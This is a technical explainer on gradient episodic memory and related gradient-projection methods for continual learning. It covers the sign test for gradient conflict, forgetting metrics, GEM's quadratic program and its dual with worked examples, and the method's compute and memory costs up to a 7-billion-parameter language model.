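# Gradient episodic memory and gradient projection in continual learning: how they limit forgetting and what they cost

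## Forgetting as a conflict between gradients

Gradient projection is a family of methods for training a neural network on a sequence of tasks while limiting how much each new task harms performance on earlier ones. The best known is gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). All of these methods use a short calculation to predict from two gradients whether a training step for the new task will raise the loss on an old one.

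A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs and from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters (also called weights), which together form a vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The gradient g of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training therefore moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

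θ_new = θ − ηg

The step size η, or learning rate, is a small positive number. In practice each step uses the gradient on a small batch of examples, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

Standard training shuffles all the data together, so the network keeps seeing examples of everything it must learn throughout training. In continual learning, one model trains on a sequence of tasks or data distributions, with little or no access to earlier data. This usually results in catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small updates for a new task on old tasks would mostly cancel out. But McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989 that simple networks lost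 old material drastically after only a little training on new material, and they called the effect catastrophic because people forget much less.

Today's language models have the same weakness. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from Meta further on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The model got better at Verilog but less accurate on science and general-knowledge questions.

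A network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can often learn both when their examples alternate, so lack of capacity is usually not the cause of forgetting. But a network can run out of capacity, and choosing its updates more carefully does not add any. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny language model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which nearly exhausted its capacity, and it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

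### What one step does to an old task

Let L_k be the loss on an earlier task k, and g_k its gradient at the current parameters. Close to θ, a smooth loss is almost linear: a small move d changes L_k by about g_k · d, where the dot stands for the inner product (multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results). A step on the new task makes the move d = −ηg. Substituting it gives

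L_k(θ − ηg) − L_k(θ) = −η (g_k · g) + O(η²)

The last term is the error of the linear approximation. It shrinks with the square of the step size, so halving the step reduces the error to about a quarter.

If the inner product g_k · g is positive, the step lowers both the old loss and the new one. If it is negative, the gradients form an angle of more than 90 degrees, and the step raises the old loss while lowering the new one, which is called interference. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define the two cases for pairs of single examples and call the favorable one transfer. They also stress that the relation is symmetric, so if learning the first example raises the loss on the second, learning the second raises the loss on the first.

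Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient is g_k = (2, 1) for the old task and g = (−1, 1) for the new one. Their inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. A gradient step on the new task with η = 0.1 changes the old loss by about −0.1 × (−1) = +0.1 and lowers the new loss by about 0.1 × (g · g) = 0.2. The tasks conflict only on the first parameter, which would have to decrease to reduce the old loss and increase to reduce the new one. They agree on the second parameter, but it adds only 1 to the inner product, while the first subtracts 2. If the new gradient were (1, 1), the inner product would be 3, and a step with the same η would lower the old loss by about 0.3.

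The first-order formula becomes less accurate as the step size grows. Suppose the old loss is a round bowl, equal to half the squared distance from its lowest point. The exact change in the old loss is then −η (g_k · g) + ½η² (g · g), which is 0.11 in the example, while the first-order formula gives 0.1. With a step size of 1, the true rise is 2 and the formula gives 1. A new gradient at a right angle to the old one, such as (1, −2), raises the old loss by 0.025 at η = 0.1, although the formula gives no change. Errors of this size matter little in a single step, but they can add up over the many steps of training.

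The bowl also shows how forgetting starts. When training on the old task has just ended, the parameters lie near the bottom, so g_k is close to zero, and so is its inner product with any new gradient. After the first step away from the bottom, g_k equals −ηg. If the new task's gradient still points in the same direction at the second step, its inner product with g_k is negative and the two gradients conflict.

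The formula holds for any update direction u, not only for g. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) write it in this general form in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*. This generality makes projection possible, because choosing a u with g_k · u ≥ 0 removes the first-order part of the harm to task k.

### How well the sign predicts forgetting

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested the prediction on five language models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. They trained each model on the benchmark questions it had answered wrongly, then counted how many of its previously correct answers became wrong. They took the previously correct questions whose gradients had a negative inner product with the gradient of the new material, and compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a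 broad exam-style benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 118 questions (37.9%) from the strongly conflicting third and none from the other.

Most of their comparisons show this pattern, but on medical questions the LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters lost 32 answers from one group and 28 from the other. The comparisons are also confounded, because the size of an inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as on how strongly they oppose each other, and a question that a model only just gets right tends to have a long gradient. Some of the answers may have been lost because they were fragile.

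The connection looks weaker in other measurements. *Geometry Conflict* (2026) compares several signals with performance at single steps as language models train on a series of tasks. The lowest cosine between gradients had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the mean score on old tasks and 0.33 with the overall score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A much stronger correlation would be surprising, because the formula describes the loss after one small step, while a benchmark score reflects the combined effect of many steps and need not change in proportion to the loss. The sign of the inner product is useful for predicting forgetting, but a method that relies on it alone will miss some forgetting.

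### Three responses to forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the standard example of penalizing changes to important weights. It adds the penalty α Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)² to the new task's loss, where F_i estimates how much the old task depends on parameter i and α sets the penalty's strength (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, 2022). Reliable estimates are hard to get for the billions of weights in a language model (*MSSR*, a 2026 paper on replay).

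Experience replay trains on a mix of stored old examples and new ones, so the old loss remains part of the training objective. It requires only old data or, for language models, substitute text generated by the model itself, with no estimate of importance.

Gradient projection restricts the direction of the update without changing the loss. It replaces a gradient that violates given constraints with the closest vector that satisfies them. GEM requires this vector to have a non-negative inner product with the gradient of every earlier task.

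These families overlap. Like replay methods, GEM keeps an episodic memory, a small store of examples from earlier tasks, but it uses the examples to compute reference gradients. These are the gradients of the loss on the stored examples, used in place of the true g_k. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that this assumes the memory is representative of the old tasks. Some surveys place GEM under replay because it stores examples, whereas van de Ven and colleagues count it among the methods that change the optimization. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library with 19 continual learning algorithms, also has a separate category for methods that constrain updates. It adds two more families, one for methods that adapt the features of pretrained models and one for methods that change the network's structure.

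### Measuring what a model keeps

To compare methods, researchers test the model on all tasks each time it finishes one. Let R(i, j) be the test accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, and let T be the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) as

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T, j), with j running from 1 to T

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (R(T, j) − R(j, j)), with j running from 1 to T − 1

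Backward transfer is thus the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of their own training and the end of the whole sequence. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later training helped. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, object that this ignores whatever happened in between. Their forgetting measure F starts from the best accuracy that the model reached on a task at any point before the final one:

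F = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (max R(l, j) − R(T, j)), with j running from 1 to T − 1 and the maximum taken over l from 1 to T − 1

An invented example with three tasks of ten classes each shows the difference.

| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

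Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (0.70 + 0.84 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.82. Backward transfer (BWT) compares that row with the diagonal: ((0.70 − 0.80) + (0.84 − 0.90)) / 2 = −0.08. The forgetting measure F is ((0.86 − 0.70) + (0.90 − 0.84)) / 2 = 0.11. It is larger than the loss in backward transfer because task 1 gained 0.06 from training on task 2 and then lost that gain. F can never be smaller than −BWT, since the diagonal entry is one of the values over which F takes the maximum.

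None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a method. A model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one with the scores reversed. A network that stops changing after the first task scores zero on both backward transfer and the forgetting measure, which indicates no forgetting, even though it has learned nothing since. For this reason, the *Riemannian Walk* paper also measures intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. Intransigence on task k is the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on all data so far, minus R(k, k). This measure is especially important for projection methods, because every constraint can remove part of the new task's gradient.

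### The benchmarks, and what the learner knows

Studies in this literature often use the same three sequences of image tasks. Permuted MNIST scrambles the pixels of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, using one fixed permutation for each task. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a fixed angle for each task, between 0 and 180 degrees. Split CIFAR-100 divides the 100 classes of a collection of small photographs among tasks, typically 20 tasks of five classes each.

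Papers can use the same benchmark in rather different ways. On Permuted MNIST, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave the learner 1,000 training images per task. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) gave it 60,000 per task, tuned their settings on the first three tasks and reported results only for the other 17. Both papers allow a single pass over each task's data in the final run, but because of these other differences, their accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

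In both papers every example comes with a task label, an integer in these benchmarks, so the learner knows during training which task it faces and when the task changes. On Split CIFAR-100 it also gets the label at test time and uses it to pick that task's output layer, so it only has to choose among five classes. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) separates problems by this kind of information. In task-incremental learning, the model gets the task label at test time. In domain-incremental learning it does not, but it doesn't need to identify the task because all tasks share the same set of answers (a rotated 7 is still a 7). In class-incremental learning, the model gets no label at test time and must choose among all the classes it has seen. On Split CIFAR-100 that would mean choosing among 100 classes instead of five. Random guessing would then be correct 1% of the time rather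 than 20%, so a good result with labels is weak evidence about performance without them.

Continual learning settings also differ in whether the learner knows when tasks change during training. In task-free continual learning, one task blends gradually into the next, so methods that update a memory or store a copy of the model at task boundaries are hard to apply. The original form of GEM needs a task label to decide which task's memory an example belongs to. Marek and colleagues note that task boundaries in language model training data are often only weakly defined.

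## Projecting one update with gradient episodic memory

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) applies the sign test at every training step and changes the update only when the test fails. For each batch, the algorithm stores new examples, computes one reference gradient per earlier task and takes the inner product of each with the new gradient. If any inner product is negative, it replaces the new gradient with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any reference gradient. It then updates the parameters as usual.

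### The memory and the sign test

GEM stores up to a fixed number M of examples. If the number of tasks T is known in advance, each task can have M/T places. Otherwise, each task's share has to shrink as new tasks arrive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato keep the last examples of each task for simplicity, and note that a better selection rule could be used instead. In their main experiments M is 5,120, or 256 examples for each of 20 tasks.

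The starting point is a limit on each old loss. Let L_t be the loss on the new task, L_k the loss on the stored examples of an earlier task k, and θ* the parameters at the end of task t − 1. The goal is to

minimize L_t(θ) subject to L_k(θ) ≤ L_k(θ*) for every k < t

GEM replaces this limit with a condition on each step. If no step raises L_k, the whole run cannot raise it, so GEM does not need to keep a copy of the old model. By the first-order formula, a step −ηz does not raise L_k if z · g_k ≥ 0, where g_k is the reference gradient of task k.

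The two conditions are not equivalent. If training on the new task has already lowered L_k well below its limit, the original problem allows later steps to raise it part of the way back, but the step-by-step condition does not. If approximation errors push L_k above its limit, the step-by-step condition rules out a further rise but does not require later steps to bring the loss back down.

The reference gradients depend on the current parameters, so GEM must recompute them at every step. The code that accompanies the paper, Facebook's *GradientEpisodicMemory*, passes all stored examples of each earlier task through the network every time. On the twentieth task, this requires 19 extra gradient computations per batch, which is the method's main computational overhead. If g · g_k is non-negative for all earlier tasks, GEM takes an ordinary gradient step with g.

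### Why the constraints are inequalities

A stricter rule would require the update to be orthogonal to every reference gradient, so that z · g_k = 0. This would keep old losses constant to first order, but it can slow learning on the new task even when the tasks don't conflict. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, g_k = (2, 1) and g = (1, 1) don't conflict, so GEM leaves g unchanged. A step with η = 0.1 then lowers the new loss by about 0.2 and also lowers the old loss. The closest vector to g that is orthogonal to g_k is (−0.2, 0.4). A step along it with the same η leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by only 0.02, a tenth as much.

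Distillation has a similar drawback because it trains the network to reproduce the predictions it made on old tasks before the new one began, including any that were wrong. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore rejected it as incompatible with positive backward transfer. Penalties like EWC's also resist parameter changes that would help an old task. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) lists the freedom to improve on old tasks as one of GEM's main advantages over these penalties.

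Some old tasks improved in the original experiments. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy on the second task rose from 45.4% just after its own training to 63.0% after all 20 tasks, and accuracy on the third rose from 48.6% to 66.2%. The fifth task started at 75.2%, reached 80.4% during later training, and ended at 71.6%. Backward transfer over the whole sequence averaged only +0.004 because large gains and losses on individual tasks nearly cancelled out.

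### The quadratic program and its dual

To find the closest permitted vector, stack the reference gradients as the rows of a matrix G. With p parameters in the network, G has t − 1 rows and p columns, and the entries of Gz are the inner products of z with the reference gradients. GEM solves

minimize ½‖z − g‖² subject to Gz ≥ 0

where the inequality applies to each entry. This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Each constraint allows half of the space, everything on one side of a plane through the origin. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a cone, and the solution is the point of the cone nearest to g.

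The program has p unknowns, which is 1,109,240 for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used on CIFAR-100. Its dual has only one unknown per earlier task. To derive it, attach a multiplier v_k ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the Lagrangian:

ℒ(z, v) = ½‖z − g‖² − vᵀGz

For a fixed v, the minimum over z lies where the derivative z − g − Gᵀv is zero, which gives

z = g + Gᵀv = g + v_1 g_1 + … + v_{t−1} g_{t−1}

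Substituting this z back into the Lagrangian leaves −½ vᵀGGᵀv − vᵀGg. The dual problem maximizes this expression over v, or equivalently

minimize ½ vᵀGGᵀv + vᵀGg subject to v ≥ 0

The original problem is convex, so the best v gives the best z through the formula above. The entries of GGᵀ are the inner products between pairs of reference gradients, and the entries of Gg are the numbers from the sign test. Once the program has these, it doesn't need the million-entry vectors until the final sum.

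At the solution, v_k (g_k · z) = 0 for every task, so a reference gradient enters the sum only if its constraint is tight, meaning z is perpendicular to g_k. The sum is also the gradient of L_t + Σ v_k L_k with the multipliers held fixed. A projected step is therefore the same as a replay step that gives each old task just enough weight, possibly zero, to stop its loss from rising.

Because z is the point in a cone nearest to g, g − z is orthogonal to z, and so g · z = ‖z‖². To first order, the projected step reduces the new task's loss in proportion to this product, so it never raises that loss. If an old task's reference gradient is exactly opposite to g, however, the solution is z = 0 and the parameters don't change.

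The paper defines G with a minus sign in front of the reference gradients but still writes Gz ≥ 0, which would prevent any step from lowering the old losses. Zhou and Li (2021), in *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory*, keep the minus sign and reverse the inequality. Stacking the gradients with a positive sign, as above and in the published code, gives the same constraint.

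### A worked example with two earlier tasks

Take a network with three parameters and two earlier tasks:

g = (−1, 0.5, 1), g_1 = (1, 0, 0), g_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

The inner products are g · g_1 = −1 and g · g_2 = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the new gradient violates both constraints. The two reference gradients have length 1 and an inner product of 0.6 with each other. The dual problem is therefore to minimize

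½(v_1² + 1.2 v_1 v_2 + v_2²) − v_1 − 0.2 v_2

over non-negative v_1 and v_2. Without the sign restriction, the minimum would be at v_1 = 1.375 and v_2 = −0.625. The negative value is not allowed, so try v_2 = 0, for which the best v_1 is 1. At that point, the slope of the objective in v_2 is 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is positive, so raising v_2 above zero would only make things worse, and (1, 0) is the solution. The projected gradient is

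z = g + 1 × g_1 + 0 × g_2 = (0, 0.5, 1)

The projected gradient's inner product is 0 with g_1 and 0.4 with g_2. Adding g_1 fixes both constraints because g_1 and g_2 have a positive inner product. With η = 0.1, the original step would have raised the old losses by about 0.1 and 0.02 while lowering the new loss by 0.225. To first order, the projected step leaves the first old loss unchanged and lowers the second by 0.04 and the new loss by 0.125.

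The forbidden solution with the negative multiplier gives z = (0, 0, 1), the vector orthogonal to both reference gradients. It lacks the middle component, which would have helped both the new task and the second old task.

GEM has to enforce the constraints together to find the nearest vector that satisfies them. Enforcing them one at a time, starting with the second, would add 0.2 g_2 and then 0.88 g_1, giving (0, 0.66, 1). This vector satisfies both constraints but is farther from g than necessary. With other gradients, the second correction could violate the constraint enforced first.

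### The margin

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also use a small constant γ ≥ 0. According to the paper, adding γ to the multipliers after solving the program favors updates that improve old tasks. The published code instead makes γ a lower bound on each multiplier while solving the program. The paper and the code both use γ = 0.5 for the reported experiments.

In the worked example, adding 0.5 to each multiplier gives v = (1.5, 0.5) and z = (0.8, 0.9, 1). The inner products of z with the two reference gradients are 0.8 and 1.2, so both old losses should fall. With a lower bound of 0.5, the solution is instead v = (0.7, 0.5) and z = (0, 0.9, 1). The inner product with g_2 is then 0.72, which is higher than without γ, but the one with g_1 is still zero. In general, the lower bound gives no safety margin to tasks whose multipliers end up above γ, and those are the tasks that needed the most correction.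 It does keep every inner product non-negative, whereas adding γ afterwards can make one negative if the reference gradients of two old tasks point in opposing directions.

The code solves the quadratic program only if at least one inner product is negative, and otherwise leaves the gradient unchanged. When it solves the program, it adds at least half of every reference gradient, even if the inner product is only slightly below zero. On the twentieth task, this gives the old tasks a total weight of at least 9.5, against 1 for the new one. Steps with a violation are therefore much closer to replaying the whole memory than the idea of a minimal correction suggests.

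In *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that the margin raised final accuracy by 1.85 percentage points on Permuted MNIST and by 1.55 on Rotated MNIST. They regard the lower bound as equivalent to requiring that z · g_k exceed some positive constant, which would leave room for errors in the reference gradients, but the example above shows that the constant can be zero. AImageLab's documentation page *GEM*, for the continual learning library Mammoth, still lists 0.5 as the default margin.

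### Twenty tasks in a single pass

The 2017 experiments used 20 tasks each from Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100. For MNIST, the network had two hidden layers of 100 units. For CIFAR-100, it was a slimmed-down ResNet18, a standard image network, with a separate output layer for each task. All models trained with plain gradient descent on batches of 10 examples. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale the projected vector afterwards, a problem that comes up later.)

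On CIFAR-100, GEM's final accuracy rose with the number of stored examples. The comparison method, iCaRL, also stores examples but assigns each image to the class with the closest average.

| Examples in memory, all tasks together | GEM | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.487 | 0.436 |
| 1,280 | 0.579 | 0.494 |
| 2,560 | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| 5,120 | 0.654 | 0.508 |

The smallest memory holds ten images per task, two for each class. At that size, GEM barely beat the same network trained on one task after another with no protection against forgetting, which reached 0.463. The largest memory holds about a tenth of the training images. The MNIST tasks had 1,000 training examples each, so the same memory holds more than a quarter of their data. Both shares are large for a setting that is supposed to offer little access to old data.

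A reviewer of the paper, in NIPS's *Reviews* (2017), asked whether the comparison with iCaRL was fair, since iCaRL can learn to tell all 100 classes apart while GEM only chooses among the five classes of a known task. The comparison is fair in this respect, because the published code for these experiments also gives iCaRL the task label and has it choose among five classes.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also varied the number of epochs on Rotated MNIST (passes through each task's data before moving on to the next). The table gives final average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT) for each setting.

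| Method | ACC, 1 epoch | ACC, 2 epochs | ACC, 5 epochs | BWT, 1 epoch | BWT, 2 epochs | BWT, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| EWC | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| Shared network, separate input layers | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.28 |
| Separate small network per task | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
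| One network, tasks in sequence | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

More passes made the unprotected network worse because it fit each new task more closely at the expense of the others. GEM improved with more passes and matched shuffled training at five epochs. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treat shuffled training as an upper bound, yet GEM beat it after a single pass, probably because shuffled training used every example exactly once, while GEM reused its stored examples at each later step. The small gain in backward transfer disappeared with more training, probably because tasks trained for only one pass had more room to improve during later tasks.

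These figures come from small, fairly noisy experiments. The published script runs each method with one random seed, and the paper's appendix gives 0.678 for GEM on CIFAR-100, while the table of memory sizes gives 0.654 for apparently the same memory. Liu and colleagues later repeated the three benchmarks several times each. GEM reached 80.5% on Permuted MNIST and 86.7% on Rotated MNIST, compared with 55.2% and 64.7% for unprotected training. On Split CIFAR-100, it led by only five points (73.6% to 68.7%), compared with more than 20 in the original experiments. The rerun used a different convolutional network and only 64 stored images per task, so the benefit of projection on this benchmark evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

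*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* warns that each additional task adds a constraint and narrows the permitted directions, so new tasks may become hard to learn. There was little sign of this after 20 tasks. On the last two CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy just after training on each was 82.0% and 72.2% with GEM, compared with 75.4% and 73.2% for unprotected training. Nineteen constraints leave plenty of room in a space of a million dimensions, but a single constraint can still block a step, as the case of opposite gradients showed.

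### What the first-order guarantee leaves out

As *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out, GEM's constraint is exact only where the loss surface is linear. Including the next term, the change in the old loss is

L_k(θ − ηz) − L_k(θ) ≈ −η (g_k · z) + ½η² zᵀH_k z

where H_k is the Hessian of the old loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how its slopes change. Suppose that both old losses in the worked example have a curvature of 4 in every direction. The projected gradient (0, 0.5, 1) has squared length 1.25, so the second term is ½η² × 4 × 1.25 = 2.5η².

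| Learning rate | Task 1, first-order change | Task 1, actual change | Task 2, first-order change | Task 2, actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.025 | −0.04 | −0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.08 | +0.02 |

The loss on the first old task rises at both learning rates, even though its constraint holds. Doubling the learning rate quadruples this rise and also makes the loss on the second task increase when it was predicted to fall. Halving the learning rate cuts the error per step to about a quarter, but covering the same distance then takes twice as many steps, so the accumulated error falls only by about half.

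GEM reacts to curvature one step late. After the step with η = 0.1, the first task's reference gradient is (1, −0.2, −0.4) and its inner product with the same z is −0.5, so repeating that step would fail the sign test. But the rise of 0.025 remains, because the constraint compares each step only with the parameters just before it.

This delay does the most damage when a new task begins. At the bottom of the bowl in the previous section, the old task's reference gradient is zero, so any update satisfies the constraint and the first step has no protection. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. They trained GEM on a class-incremental version of MNIST, with two new digits per task. Accuracy on old digits dropped sharply after each switch to a new task and then partly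 recovered. This drop and recovery, which they call the stability gap, was considerably larger for GEM than for experience replay.

The near-zero gradient may not be the whole explanation. De Lange and colleagues found that GEM made large corrections just after a switch, which indicates that the sign test was detecting conflicts. But early in training on the third and fourth tasks, the corrections fell almost to zero for a few updates, and the new task's gradient dominated. They leave open why this happens in GEM. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) suggests a different cause, which is that GEM optimizes only the new task's loss, whereas replay optimizes an approximation of the loss on all tasks together. On that view, a constraint can at best slow the damage, and recovery requires an objective that includes the old tasks. This fits the fact that GEM's condition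 on each update does not push the old losses down, but the paper offers it as an expectation.

Even with infinitely small steps, GEM protects only the loss on its stored examples. Suppose the true gradient of the first task in the worked example is (1, −0.1, 0), but the gradient computed from memory is (1, 0, 0). The projected gradient has an inner product of zero with the memory gradient but −0.05 with the true gradient, so the step raises the first task's true loss. Projection places the update exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, so even a small error in the wrong direction puts it outside.

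Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the inner product with the true gradient is no smaller than the one with the reference gradient minus an error Δ. Part of Δ shrinks with the square root of the number of stored examples, so halving that part takes four times the memory. As a remedy, they impose several constraints per old task, for instance one for each layer of the network and each half of the memory. These constraints are stricter than a single one, because a gradient that satisfies the constraint on every part also satisfies the constraint on the whole, but the reverse is not true. On Split CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 73.6% to 75.5%. Splitting the memory into thirds worked less well than splitting it in half, probably because the constraints then left too little freedom to learn.

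*SLE-FNO* (2026), a paper on continual learning for networks that model physical systems, uses k-means clustering to choose a more representative set of stored examples. It also uses a single averaged constraint instead of one per task.

The last gap is between training data and test data. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) reports an extreme case on Rotated MNIST. Just after learning the first task, a network classified 85% of that task's test images correctly. Further training on only the task's few stored examples reduced test accuracy to 40%, because the network memorized them. Such steps lower the loss on the stored examples, so they would have satisfied GEM's constraint.

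The danger is smaller in ordinary use because GEM takes its main gradient from new data and uses the memory only to correct conflicts. The same paper found that memorizing the stored examples need not harm test accuracy if the network trains on the new task at the same time. It also found that A-GEM, a variant that needs less computation because it uses one averaged constraint, stayed below 100% accuracy on the stored examples even after 1,000 training samples.

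## Counting the cost of a projected step

Before GEM can project an update, it has to compute a reference gradient for every earlier task and hold them all in memory at once. The projection works on very long vectors but needs little arithmetic, so most of the extra time usually goes to computing the reference gradients from stored examples. For a large model, these gradients also need more memory than a single GPU has.

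### A formula for each part

Let P be the number of parameters, t the number of earlier tasks (so the network is now learning task t + 1), m the number of stored examples per task and b the number of new examples in a batch. For a language model, let s be the number of tokens per example.

Training on one token takes about 6P arithmetic operations. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass repeats this work twice, once to find the slope for the weight and once to carry the error back to the layer below. This rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in a language model's attention layers, which matter for very long texts. The gradient of the new batch then costs about 6P × b × s operations, and the reference gradients cost

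6P × t × m × s

The ratio between the two is tm/b if stored and new examples have the same length. It doesn't depend on the network's size.

GEM holds t reference gradients and the new gradient, so it needs memory for (t + 1)P numbers, while an ordinary step needs memory for P.

For the projection, each inner product takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2P operations. The sign test needs t of them, which costs 2tP. If the test fails, the quadratic program also needs the inner products between the reference gradients. There are t(t + 1)/2 different ones, and they cost t(t + 1)P. Adding the weighted reference gradients to g at the end costs another 2tP. The total is

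t(t + 1)P + 4tP = (t² + 5t)P

*GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA* (Tekmen, Yin and Tong, 2026) gives the same growth rates for GEM's exact projection, with time proportional to t²P and memory to tP. The projection also requires solving a quadratic program, but this has only t unknowns, so for twenty tasks its arithmetic is negligible compared with operations on vectors with millions of entries.

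The projection takes (t + 5)/(6ms) times as much compute as the reference gradients. With 20 earlier tasks, the two take equal compute if each task's memory holds about four tokens. Any useful memory of text holds far more than that, so the projection takes far less compute than the reference gradients.

Skipping the projection when no tasks conflict saves little computation, because GEM has to compute every reference gradient before it can run the sign test. With many tasks, GEM can rarely skip the projection anyway. Chaudhry and colleagues counted violations on Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100 and found that GEM eventually violated a constraint at almost every step.

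### Why GEM cannot reuse old gradients

Each task's gradient changes as updates move the parameters, so computing it only once, at the end of that task, would avoid the repeated passes but make later steps rely on an outdated gradient. After a small move d, the gradient of task k changes by about H_k d, where H_k is the Hessian of its loss.

In the curved version of the previous section's worked example, a single step turned a satisfied constraint into a violated one. A sign test using the old gradient would have missed this conflict and allowed the same step again.

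The end of a task is a bad time to take the gradient of its loss, because the gradient is then close to zero and mostly noise from the choice of examples. Methods that keep directions from earlier tasks can use gradients of the network's outputs, which need not be close to zero when the loss is low. A saved gradient also becomes outdated over a long sequence of tasks. In the Split CIFAR-100 runs by Chaudhry and colleagues, each task takes 250 updates, so a gradient saved at the end of the first task would be 3,750 updates old by the start of the seventeenth.

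Recomputing the reference gradients only every tenth step would cut the compute they need by a factor of ten. The constraints would then lag up to nine updates behind the parameters, on top of GEM's existing one-step delay.

### A small image network

Chaudhry and colleagues ran GEM on 17 tasks of Split CIFAR-100, with 65 stored images per task. On the last task, GEM passes all 16 × 65 = 1,040 stored images from the 16 earlier tasks through the network for every batch of 10 new ones.

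Steps earlier in the sequence process fewer stored images. The number of previous tasks rises from 0 to 16 and averages 8, so the average step processes 520 stored images. Over the whole run, GEM processes 53 times as many images as plain training.

Memory is not a problem for a network of this size. It has about 1.1 million parameters, so a gradient stored in 32-bit numbers takes 4.4 MB. Facebook's GEM code reserves space at the start for one gradient per task, which comes to 89 MB for all 20 tasks.

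The projection also takes little computation, at 336P operations with 16 earlier tasks. The passes over the 1,040 stored images would take 6,240P operations at 6P per image, and they actually take many more because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

### A language model with 7 billion parameters

For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes 14 GB, as much as the weights. Twenty reference gradients take 280 GB, more than three 80 GB GPUs can hold. Ordinary training of such a model with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradient and the optimizer's records, or about 112 GB in total. Adding GEM's reference gradients would more than triple the memory needed.

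The stored examples themselves take almost no space. Suppose each of the 20 earlier tasks has 64 stored texts of 1,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, the whole memory takes about 5 MB. Suppose also that each batch contains 32 new texts of the same length. One step then takes the following number of operations.

| Part of the step | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the new batch | 6Pbs | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
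| Twenty reference gradients | 6Ptms | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sign test | 2tP | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Inner products between reference gradients | t(t + 1)P | 2.9 × 10¹² |
| Final weighted sum | 2tP | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |

Computing the reference gradients takes 40 times as many operations as processing the new batch. The operations in the last three rows together come to about 0.3% of those for the new batch. On hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the new batch would take 3.4 seconds, the reference gradients 134 seconds and the projection about a hundredth of a second.

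The projection takes a little longer than its operation count suggests. An inner product uses each number only a few times, far fewer than a large matrix multiplication does, so reading the numbers from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. At 3 terabytes per second, roughly the memory speed of a recent data-center GPU, reading 280 GB takes 0.09 seconds. The sign test, the inner products between reference gradients, and the final sum each need one such read, for a total of about 0.3 seconds. This is noticeable next to an ordinary step of 3.4 seconds, but tiny next to the time the reference gradients take.

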